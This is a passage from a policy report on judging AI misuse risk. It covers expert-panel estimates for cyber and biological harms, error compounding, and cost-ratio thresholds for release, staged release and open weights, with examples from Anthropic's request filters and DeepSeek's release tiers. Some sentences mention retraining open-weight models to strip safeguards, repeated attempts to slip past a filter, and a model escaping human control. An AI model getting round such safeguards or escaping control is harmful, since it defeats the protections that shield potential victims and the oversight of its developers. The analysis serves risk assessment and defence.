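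The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They had 7.5 minutes to read and answer, 5 minutes to discuss, and 2.5 minutes to revise.

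Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two separate groups, and the next table shows the range of their final estimates. The published answers for the three hardest puzzles come from three people in Group A and two in Group B.

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
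|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The two groups nearly agreed about weak models but disagreed widely about strong ones. For the hardest puzzle, the average of the five answers was 58%, about 12 percentage points from the nearest individual estimate. If a developer strengthened its safeguards whenever the estimated chance of success reached 50%, a model that could solve the hardest puzzle would trigger stronger safeguards under Group A's estimates but not under Group B's.

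Group A argued that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that each puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones. Its members also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well.

Discussion seems to have widened the gap between the groups. For the puzzle that took about four hours, the lowest first estimate in Group A was 40% and the highest in Group B was 35%, 5 points apart. After the discussions, that gap was 22 points, mainly because the Group A member at 40% had moved up to 55%. Everyone had the same written information about the puzzle, so the wider gap probably came from the arguments each group happened to hear. Anyone who saw only one group's final answers would have thought the experts agreed.

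But the discussion also exposed misunderstandings. One expert first estimated a 75% chance of success with a model that could solve only the easiest puzzle, then lowered this to 30% after five minutes. Others wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or only once. Organisers should settle these points in advance so that all the experts are answering the same question. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

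Murray and colleagues suggest running trials with people instead of more puzzles of this kind. They don't expect more puzzles to settle the disagreement, because the experts differed on what solving one implies about real attacks.

### Using language models in place of experts

SaferAI's next project covered nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, that scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, and every estimate needed a range and a reason.

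For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%.

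Such gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower than the human panel's, the expected loss would be 0.3³ = 2.7% of the panel's figure, or 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

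The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human ones did, perhaps because all five were the same language model. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, their estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 reduced the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but the researchers noticed another cause in the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

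A narrower range can reduce the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the earlier example, the most likely cost of an attack was $2 million, but the mean was $4 million because the cost could reach $15 million. If a simulated expert kept the same best guess but gave a range of $1 million to $3 million, the mean would fall to $2 million. AI would then seem to have halved the mean damage, although nobody had given a reason to think so.

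The human panel had problems too. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should perhaps have been less certain and given wider ranges, but only some did. Correlations between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

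A specialist reviewed each baseline, and one cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors in a baseline, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and a deliberately false number may be easier to spot than an honest mistake.

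None of these checks compared the estimated effect of AI with what happens in real attacks. The ransomware comparison shows how closely a language model reproduced the opinions of nine people, who may have been wrong. The other eight scenarios had no human panel for comparison. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, although they think the results can help people compare risks.

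### Whether narrower questions help

As with Righetti's model, splitting a harm into parts shows people where they disagree and makes each question easier to answer. But multiplying the answers also multiplies their errors.

Suppose an attack has five steps, with true success probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50%, 40% and 25%, so the whole attack has a 1% chance of success. An expert's estimate for each step is always wrong by a factor of two, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

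| Steps estimated too high | Chance of this happening | Estimate for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 32% |
| 4 | 16% | 8% |
| 3 | 31% | 2% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 0 | 3% | 0.03% |

The errors usually cancel out in part, and the final estimate has a 62% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. But the highest possible estimate is 1,024 times the lowest. If the threshold were 5%, the expert would wrongly put this attack above it 19% of the time.

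If *n* independent steps are each wrong by a factor of *r*, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about *r*^√*n*. For five steps that are each wrong by a factor of two, that is 2^√5, or 4.7. So splitting the question is worthwhile if a direct estimate would typically be wrong by more than a factor of about five.

That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. An expert who overestimates how useful AI is to criminals will probably do so at every step. If all five estimates are double the true value, the result is 32 times the true value, which is worse than a direct estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. To compare the two methods fairly, organisers could choose a type of attack whose success rate they already know, then ask one panel about the whole attack and another about its steps.

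The way organisers combine experts' answers can introduce an error. Suppose one expert thinks attackers have a 10% chance of getting into a network and a 90% chance of stealing the data once inside. Another expert thinks the chances are 90% and 10%. Both therefore believe the whole attack has a 9% chance of succeeding. If the organisers average the answers for each step first, they get 50% for both steps. Multiplying these gives 25%, nearly three times what either expert believes. SaferAI's cyber models avoid this by taking all the numbers from one expert at a time.

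The experts must also estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose half of all criminal groups can get into a network, and the same half can steal the data. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, but a randomly chosen group has a 50% chance of succeeding at both.

Splitting can also miss some attacks, because a list of steps describes particular routes and attackers may find another. Murray and colleagues recommend against splitting a step if data on its overall outcome already exist. If insurers know how often attackers get into small companies, for example, reviewers can use that figure without listing every way in.

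### Forecasting an epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

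The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. Participants also considered 13 hypothetical AI test results. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert thought that if this happened by early 2026, the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 would be 1.5%, five times as high.

Most participants didn't expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey. A developer that had relied on the forecast would have expected another five years to prepare its safeguards.

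The true risk may not now be 1.5%, because experts who misjudged how hard the test would be for AI may also have misjudged how much a model that passes it would help an attacker. The median expert also put the risk at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That is slightly less than for the troubleshooting test, though the influenza capability sounds far more dangerous. With only 46 experts, the small difference may be noise, but one would expect the influenza estimate to be much higher.

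The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A developer deciding on a release controls only the safeguards on its own models.

Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people for the same institute, asking a similar question about 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). This time an outbreak also counted if it caused $1 trillion in damage. By the time of this survey, AI had reached the troubleshooting capability, so the earlier panel's conditional forecast implied a risk of about 1.5%. The new panel's median was 0.3%. The people and the wording were different, so the two forecasts don't necessarily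 contradict each other, but a reviewer's risk estimate could differ fivefold depending on which panel they chose. Estimates within the new panel varied even more, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

### When experts agree but are wrong

Parry and colleagues could also check some of the forecasts, because they had asked the panel what percentage of novices would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before its results came out. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their median forecast was 40% for novices with AI and 30% for those with only the internet, while the actual results were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%, and biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that virologists are generally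 worse at forecasting.

This panel overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, but the Institute's earlier panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on the troubleshooting test. Reviewers therefore can't correct expert estimates just by raising or lowering all of them.

The trial made it possible to try something close to Cooke's method. Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters on 12 questions with known answers and looked separately at the best 15, which amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% in this group and 0.3% in the whole panel. But the questions were about the results of a single trial, so a forecaster who simply expected novices to do badly could have done well on many of them.

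Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates were much closer together. This agreement might justify more confidence in the new figure if it came from the trial's results, but not if forecasters moved towards each other to avoid standing out. The survey can't show which happened because everyone saw both the results and the forecasts.

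The panel also predicted the result of a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. Even if the true success rate were 7%, this would happen only 18% of the time. The narrow range therefore shows that the forecasters had similar opinions, but it is a poor guide to how close the result would be to their forecasts.

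Asking more experts helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent experts.

A developer that asks its own staff whether a model has reached a threshold is likely to have this problem. Its researchers may know the model better than any outsider, but they have seen the same test results, use the same tools and may gain from a launch. Suppose all 20 researchers in a survey say that a model could not replace a junior colleague. Using the earlier calculation for 20 harmless releases, the developer can reasonably infer that no more than about 14% of similar researchers would disagree. But this puts no limit on the chance that all 20 are wrong.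 The developer would learn more by including outsiders, collecting everyone's answers and reasons before any discussion, and later comparing the answers with what the model turned out to be able to do.

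## Setting the line by the costs of both errors

If a panel of experts puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 3%, reviewers still can't decide from that number alone whether to release it. The risk may be worth taking for a useful product if the danger is some stolen passwords, but probably not if it's an epidemic. To set the highest chance they will accept, reviewers have to compare the harm of releasing a dangerous model with the harm of withholding a safe one.

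### Who bears each cost

If reviewers underestimate a model's risk, the victims of its misuse suffer most of the harm. They usually have no connection to the developer and never agreed to the risk. Some of the harm is permanent, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't stop further misuse.

The costs of overestimating risk are spread more widely.

| Cost of withholding a safe model | Who bears it |
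|---|---|
| Research happens later or not at all | Scientists, and people who need the results, such as patients |
| Weaker defence | Organisations whose security staff can't use the model to find flaws |
| Lost revenue | The developer, its investors and firms that build on its models |
| Users move to a less guarded model | Victims of the misuse that the other model allows |
| Warnings lose credibility | People whom a later, correct warning would have protected |

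The last two costs can make an overcautious decision dangerous. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of dangerous models, but after many false alarms, officials ignore half of the reviewers' warnings. The officials then stop only 40% of dangerous models, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, C_FP the cost of withholding a safe model, and C_FN the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Both costs are measured against the correct decision, so a correct decision costs nothing. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Withholding is cheaper when

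*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which means *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the line. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so reviewers can use any unit, such as millions of dollars. In the next table, C_FP is 10 and *p* is 3%.

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Line | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of withholding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 2.7 | 9.7 | Release |
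| 990 | 1% | 29.7 | 9.7 | Withhold |

Two reviewers could therefore agree completely about the 3% and still disagree about the release.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a developer's line how much worse it considers a false negative than a false positive. A developer that withholds models with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous is acting as if a false negative were 19 times as bad as a false positive. With a line of 1%, the ratio is 99. Requiring stronger safeguards whenever nobody can rule out danger implies a very high ratio, or safeguards that impose very little burden. A developer that finds the implied ratio absurd should move its line.

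People who count only their own losses will put the line in the wrong place. Suppose a false positive causes society a loss of 10, of which 6 is the developer's lost revenue, and a false negative causes a loss of 540, of which only 5 falls on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. The right line for society is 10/550, or 1.8%, while the developer would prefer 6/11, or 55%. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but hardly at all for a delayed product has the opposite incentive. If that official counts the false positive as 1 instead of 10, the line falls to about 0.2%.

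Adding up everyone's losses is a moral choice. Koessler and colleagues point out that criteria for accepting risks reflect ethical views that people rarely state, and that limits on risk mostly follow the principle of utility. Limits can also reflect other principles. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Reviewers of an AI model could similarly give extra weight to harm to people who don't benefit from the model.

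### When nobody knows how bad the harm would be

If reviewers think the two values of C_FN in the table are equally likely, they should use the mean, (90 + 990)/2 = 540, which gives a line of 1.8%. The expected cost is then 16.2 for release and still 9.7 for withholding, so they should withhold the model.

Averaging the two lines instead would be a mistake, because the average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, which would lead the reviewers to release the model. Similarly, if several equally credible experts disagree about *p*, reviewers should use the mean of their answers rather than the median.

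The reviewers don't need a precise figure for severity, because at a probability of 3% withholding the model has the lower expected cost whenever C_FN is above about 323. Even if they gave the higher value only a 30% chance of being right, the mean C_FN would be 360, so they should still withhold the model.

Better evidence on severity would be worth up to 3.5 to the reviewers. If they could find out which value was right before deciding, they would release the model in the mild case, at an expected cost of 2.7, and withhold it in the severe case, at an expected cost of 9.7. The average is 6.2, which is 3.5 less than the expected cost of 9.7 if they have to decide now.

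Using a mean for *p* and a mean for C_FN assumes that the two are unrelated. Suppose instead that the reviewers give equal weight to two accounts of the danger. In one, there is a 5% chance of harm costing 90, and in the other, a 1% chance of harm costing 990. The mean probability is still 3% and the mean cost is still 540, but the expected cost of release is (4.5 + 9.9)/2 = 7.2, so they should release the model. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the worse harm is more likely, the expected cost is 25.2. Reviewers should therefore multiply probability by cost within each account before they average.

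### Staged release as a third option

Suppose the reviewers have a third choice, which is to release the model to a small vetted group first. If the model is safe, this costs 2, because most people have to wait. If it is dangerous, the limited release causes a tenth of the harm of a full release. With a 3% probability that the model is dangerous and a mean C_FN of 540, the expected costs are as follows.

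| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.03 × 540 | 16.2 |
| Withholding | 0.97 × 10 | 9.7 |
| Staged release | 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 54 | 3.6 |

Staging also has the lowest loss if the reviewers know the severity. When C_FN is 90, the loss is 2.2 for staging and 2.7 for full release. When C_FN is 990, it is 4.9 for staging and 9.7 for withholding. People who disagree about severity may therefore still agree to stage the release.

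Adding staged release as a third option creates two lines instead of one. If the losses from each error stay the same, full release has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is below about 0.4%, staging does between 0.4% and 13%, and withholding does above 13%. A developer that considers only release and withholding will fully release or withhold many systems that it should stage.

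### When staging fails

These results depend heavily on the assumption that staging prevents nine-tenths of the harm. If it prevented only half, its cost would be 10.0 and withholding would be slightly better. Staging could be this much less effective if one successful attacker is enough to cause most of the damage, or if the danger comes from the model escaping human control, because limiting the number of users doesn't help much in either case. Staging is also worse than withholding if the harm is extreme, with C_FN above about 2,600, because even the tenth of the harm that staging doesn't prevent is then too large.

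Downloadable weights are particularly hard to release in stages, because anyone in the first group can pass them on. If a developer sends the files to 500 people and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. A safer way to stage an open-weight release is to offer the model online first and publish the files later.

A first stage without incidents may also be weak evidence about the safety of a full release. If one in 10,000 members of the public would misuse a model, a random group of 500 would include no such person 95% of the time. Vetting makes the group safer but less like the public, which weakens the evidence further.

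Suppose the first stage has a 50% chance of revealing the danger if there is one. If nothing goes wrong, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 3% to 1.5%, still well above the 0.4% line for full release. To get below that line, the stage would need about an 87% chance of revealing the danger, assuming another stage would cost as much as the first. A developer that widens access on a fixed schedule, regardless of what it learns, delays the full risk but does little to reduce it.

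### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar trade-off. Approving a useless drug corresponds to releasing a dangerous model, and rejecting an effective drug corresponds to withholding a safe one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used Bayesian decision analysis to show how the best error rate for drug approval varies with the stakes.

A simplified trial shows why it varies. Suppose half the drugs that companies test are effective. The trial gives each drug a score. Scores average 0 for useless drugs and 3 for effective ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Regulators approve a drug if its score is above a cutoff *c*. A higher cutoff keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more effective ones.

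Let *k* be the cost of approving a useless drug divided by the cost of rejecting an effective one. At the best cutoff, *c*, a small move adds as much expected cost as it saves. For bell-shaped scores, this means e^(3*c* − 4.5) = *k*, so *c* = 1.5 + ln(*k*)/3.

| Situation | *k* | Best cutoff | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal disease with no treatment | 0.1 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |
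| Equal costs | 1 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Mild illness with good treatments | 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |

A regulator who always allowed a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug would use a cutoff of 1.96. In this example, that cutoff is best only if approving a useless drug is about four times as bad as rejecting an effective one. It would be too strict for the fatal disease and too lenient for the mild illness.

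By the same reasoning, AI developers shouldn't use one pass mark for every kind of harm they test for, because a mistake about a model's ability to write spam does much less damage than a mistake about its ability to help with a biological weapon. They can consistently apply a strict rule to biological weapons and a lenient one to spam.

But reviewers of AI models can't simply copy the method, because they know much less than drug regulators do. Regulators can estimate how many people have a disease and how many die of it, and they can use records of earlier trials to estimate how often a new drug is effective. Reviewers have no such record for a novel capability, and the severity of misuse may be uncertain by a factor of 100 or more.

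A larger drug trial also makes both errors less likely. With four times as many patients, an effective drug's average score in the example doubles to 6, and if both errors are equally bad, both error rates fall from 6.7% to about 0.1%. Running four times as many capability tests wouldn't have the same effect, because the tests don't measure how many people want to misuse the model or how well potential victims could defend themselves.

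The harm is also distributed differently. A patient who takes a drug that turns out to be useless is also the person who might have benefited, and can be told about the risk, but most victims of AI misuse don't get to choose whether to accept it. Attackers also look for ways around an AI model's safeguards, whereas a drug's risks don't adapt in this way. And a regulator who withdraws a drug can stop most of the harm, but a developer can't withdraw model weights that people have downloaded.

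### The argument for precaution

According to the precautionary argument, when a harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, anyone who wants to release the model should first have to show that it is safe, instead of weighing missed dangers against false alarms.

This argument is most convincing when reviewers can't trust the formula's inputs. If harm is heavy-tailed, the mean of C_FN depends mostly on events that nobody has seen, so a calculation that favours release may reflect only the cases the reviewers imagined. Withholding a model is also easier to reverse, because a developer can still release it later but can't take back weights once they are published.

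Reviewers can calculate the value of being able to wait. Suppose a delay of a few months causes a loss of 2 if the model is safe, and research during the delay would settle whether it is dangerous. The expected loss is 0.97 × 2, or about 1.9, which is lower than that of staging because a dangerous model is never released. Anthropic delayed at an earlier stage, postponing the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

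One reply is that withholding a model can also cause irreversible harm. If withholding it delays the discovery of a treatment by a year, patients whom the treatment would have saved die during that year. A rule against any action with a chance of irreversible harm would forbid both release and withholding, so reviewers couldn't use it to choose between them.

The burden of proof may also be impossible to meet. If C_FN is a million and C_FP is 10, the line is 0.001%, and no capability test could show that the probability is below that. Reviewers would then withhold every model, including many that would strengthen defences. If nobody learns anything during a delay, the developer incurs a cost of 1.9 and faces the same decision as before.

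These replies are much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary one. A developer can withhold a model by default and state in advance what evidence would justify releasing it. The case for doing so is strongest for open weights with a novel capability, because a mistaken release can't be undone, and weakest for a model that the developer hosts and can switch off.

### The argument from marginal risk

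Many people who favour release object that reviewers often count harm that would happen anyway. If an attacker could do the same thing with a model that is already available, withholding the new one does not prevent that harm. C_FN should therefore include only the additional harm, or marginal risk, that results from the release.

This objection is correct about the formula, and accounting for it can reverse a decision. Suppose attackers would cause half of the 540 in harm with other tools even if the developer withheld the model. C_FN then falls to 270, and the line rises from 1.8% to 3.6%. A model with a 3% chance of being dangerous moves from above the line to below it.

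Anthropic uses marginal risk to decide what its model Claude Fable 5 may do. The company tries to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because this helps defenders and gives attackers little advantage.

However, marginal risk can be used to excuse harm for which several developers are jointly responsible. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and either release alone would cause the full 540 in harm. Each company can truthfully say that its own release would add no harm if the other goes ahead. If both reason this way, both will release, and neither will have counted any of the harm. Risk creep, the build-up of small increases that each look acceptable, causes a similar problem.

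The argument also leaves out the benefit of delay. If a rival is likely to publish an equivalent model in six months, withholding this one still prevents six months of misuse and gives companies time to repair their systems. Reviewers should reduce C_FN only for substitutes they have tested, and should keep a separate estimate of the combined risk from all released models.

### The case against restriction

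Some people go further and argue that restricting powerful models does more harm than good even when the additional risk is real. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek makes a version of this case for open weights. The company argues that publishing weights speeds up research and economic innovation, lets outsiders check how a model behaves, and lets organisations keep their data on their own machines. It also argues that defenders who can adapt a model themselves depend less on any single provider, whose failure could otherwise leave them all exposed.

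Restriction also gives a few companies and governments the power to decide who may use the best tools. They may use that power to favour their friends, and a hospital in a poor country is unlikely to be among the first to get access. If only some countries restrict their models, users may switch to models from other countries. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that the Trump administration raised the idea of banning Chinese open-weight models, and that US technology companies, large and small, objected to restrictions on open-weight models from any country.

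Governments may also see strategic benefits in open releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* notes that they put Chinese technology into use around the world. Beijing could have stopped the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so the article concludes that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. That seems right, but their decision is weak evidence that the risk was low, because they may not have examined it closely or may have accepted it for benefits that mostly went to China.

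A developer can often provide much of the benefit of openness without publishing everything. For example, it can give security staff early access to a hosted model or let outside researchers inspect a model under supervision. Publishing a new model also adds only the benefit it offers beyond the best model already available for download. If existing open models are good enough for most research, withholding the newest one sacrifices less than the general case for openness suggests.

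Whether a model helps defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of attack. A company can often install a patch within days, so finding software flaws early may be a net benefit. Nobody can immunize people against a new virus that quickly. So an argument for openness that works for cybersecurity may not work for biology.

Developers can also try to remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced abilities for cyberattack, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. This keeps most of the benefit if the reduction lasts. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. Reviewers would have to test whether such training also restores the dangerous ability.

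Critics of restriction are right that developers and officials often set C_FP too low, since nobody sees the research that didn't happen. But a larger C_FP only raises the line. In this example, with C_FN at 540, C_FP would have to rise from 10 to about 17 before reviewers should prefer full release to withholding at a probability of 3%, and staged release might still be better than either.

### The safety margin in Fable 5's filters

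Anthropic faces the same trade-off whenever someone sends Fable 5 a cybersecurity request. Its filters, separate AI systems that check for dangerous uses, sort these requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power plant | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them, developing exploits | Block until it has better controls on who gets access |
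| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, although the filters will block some by mistake |

The categories reflect the harm done by both missed dangers and false alarms. Anthropic prohibits requests that would help attackers much more than defenders, so blocking them does little harm. High-risk requests are harder to judge because security professionals make them every day. The same request may come from a thief or from someone a company has hired to test its defences, and the wording alone may not show which.

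The safety margin is the group of mostly harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic widened this margin for Fable 5, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

An example with invented error rates shows what a larger margin can cost. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
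|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller margin | 900 (90%) | 100 | 9,990 (1%) |
| Larger margin | 980 (98%) | 20 | 49,950 (5%) |

The larger margin stops 80 more harmful requests but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each harmful request stopped. It is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request does more than 500 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true if the missed request produces ransomware and the block only wastes a minute of someone's time. It is less likely if the blocked user is trying to stop an attack already under way.

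Attackers can also try again, so a filter's catch rate for single requests is a poor guide to how well it stops a determined person. If a filter catches each attempt independently with a probability of 98%, an attacker who makes 35 attempts has about an even chance of getting one through. With a 90% filter, seven attempts give about the same chance. In practice, repeated attempts may be easy to notice, and Anthropic also uses access controls, safety training and later monitoring.

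Anthropic can adjust its margin more easily than a developer can reverse an open-weight release. It receives many requests and could check a sample of those it blocked, then narrow the margin if too many were blocked by mistake. Better information about users could reduce both kinds of error. If Anthropic knew which users were authorised to test a company's defences, it could allow their requests without allowing the same requests from strangers.

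### DeepSeek's rule for downloads

DeepSeek can't rely on such filters once it has published a model's weights, so it judges downloads separately from online access. Its December 2026 policy divides models into three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | Ability in an area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
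| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier models that developers offer under controlled access | Further analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | Written evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the committee |

DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a model that is average overall can still be in L3 for one area. 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that reviewers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk enough. For L2 models offered for download, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after publication and considers releasing the model in stages.

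The cost-ratio rule supports setting different lines for online access and downloadable weights. Suppose filters and the developer's ability to switch off a hosted model reduce C_FN from 540, the value for downloadable weights, to 54. With C_FP at 10, the line is 16% for online access and 1.8% for a download. If a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous, the developer can therefore offer it online but should keep the weights private.

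Once the model is online, withholding the download also does less harm, because most users already have access. If this reduces C_FP from 10 to 4, the line for the download falls to 0.7%. The reduction would be smaller for organisations that need to run the model on their own machines, an option Exame describes as one of the attractions of Chinese models. DeepSeek similarly writes that the question is usually which channel to release a model through and under what conditions, rather than whether to release it.

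The three tiers also combine the arguments about marginal risk and precaution. In L1, DeepSeek assumes that a model weaker than existing open ones adds little danger. In L3, it withholds the weights by default and requires evidence to publish them. Its reviewers must record severity, likelihood and uncertainty, along with the marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which is a sensible precaution against risk creep.

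But the boundary between L1 and L2 depends on what other developers do. If a less careful company publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model may move from L2 to L1, and its weights then no longer need committee approval. The strongest open model is a convenient reference point, but a weaker model can still add risk if it is much cheaper to run or if more people know how to use it.

The L3 rule depends on how large a safety margin DeepSeek considers sufficient, and 程 notes that quantifying this margin remains an open problem. A small margin helps little if the risk estimate is poor. Suppose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the estimated risk is half the acceptable limit, there is about a 26% chance that the true risk is above the limit. If the estimate is a tenth of the limit, the chance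 is about 2%. The limits, which DeepSeek calls red lines, rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion still at an early stage.

Liu also questions whether companies will keep their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. Their record gives some reason for doubt. An October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian report, found published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek now promises to publish a summary of its test results and its reasons for each release. However, it requires only an internal record of the safety margin for an L3 download, so outsiders may be unable to check the number the decision depends on.

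## Putting the decision to a committee of several disciplines

At DeepSeek, an internal committee decides whether to release the company's strongest downloadable models, and other large developers also have groups review the evidence before a launch. A committee can draw on knowledge that no single reviewer has. Its members' mistakes may partly cancel out, and it can include people who gain nothing from the launch and are willing to argue against it.

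In biology, researchers once published how they had made a strain of mousepox that killed mice normally resistant to the virus. Somebody might be able to use the same technique to make smallpox more dangerous. But as Holtcamp (2012) explains in *One Study, Two Paths*, neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox stocks, so they were poorly placed to judge the risk. Consulting more virologists wouldn't have helped, because they needed somebody with a security clearance.

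### How much averaging helps

Suppose *n* committee members estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. Each member's errors have a standard deviation of *s*, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

The square root of this is the typical error of the average. The next table shows it as a share of one member's typical error.

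| Members | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 68% | 82% |
| 9 | 33% | 54% | 75% |
| 25 | 20% | 48% | 72% |
| No limit | 0% | 45% | 71% |

Nine members with independent errors cut the typical error to a third of one member's, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to about three quarters. Adding members shrinks the second part of the formula but doesn't change the first part, *r*.

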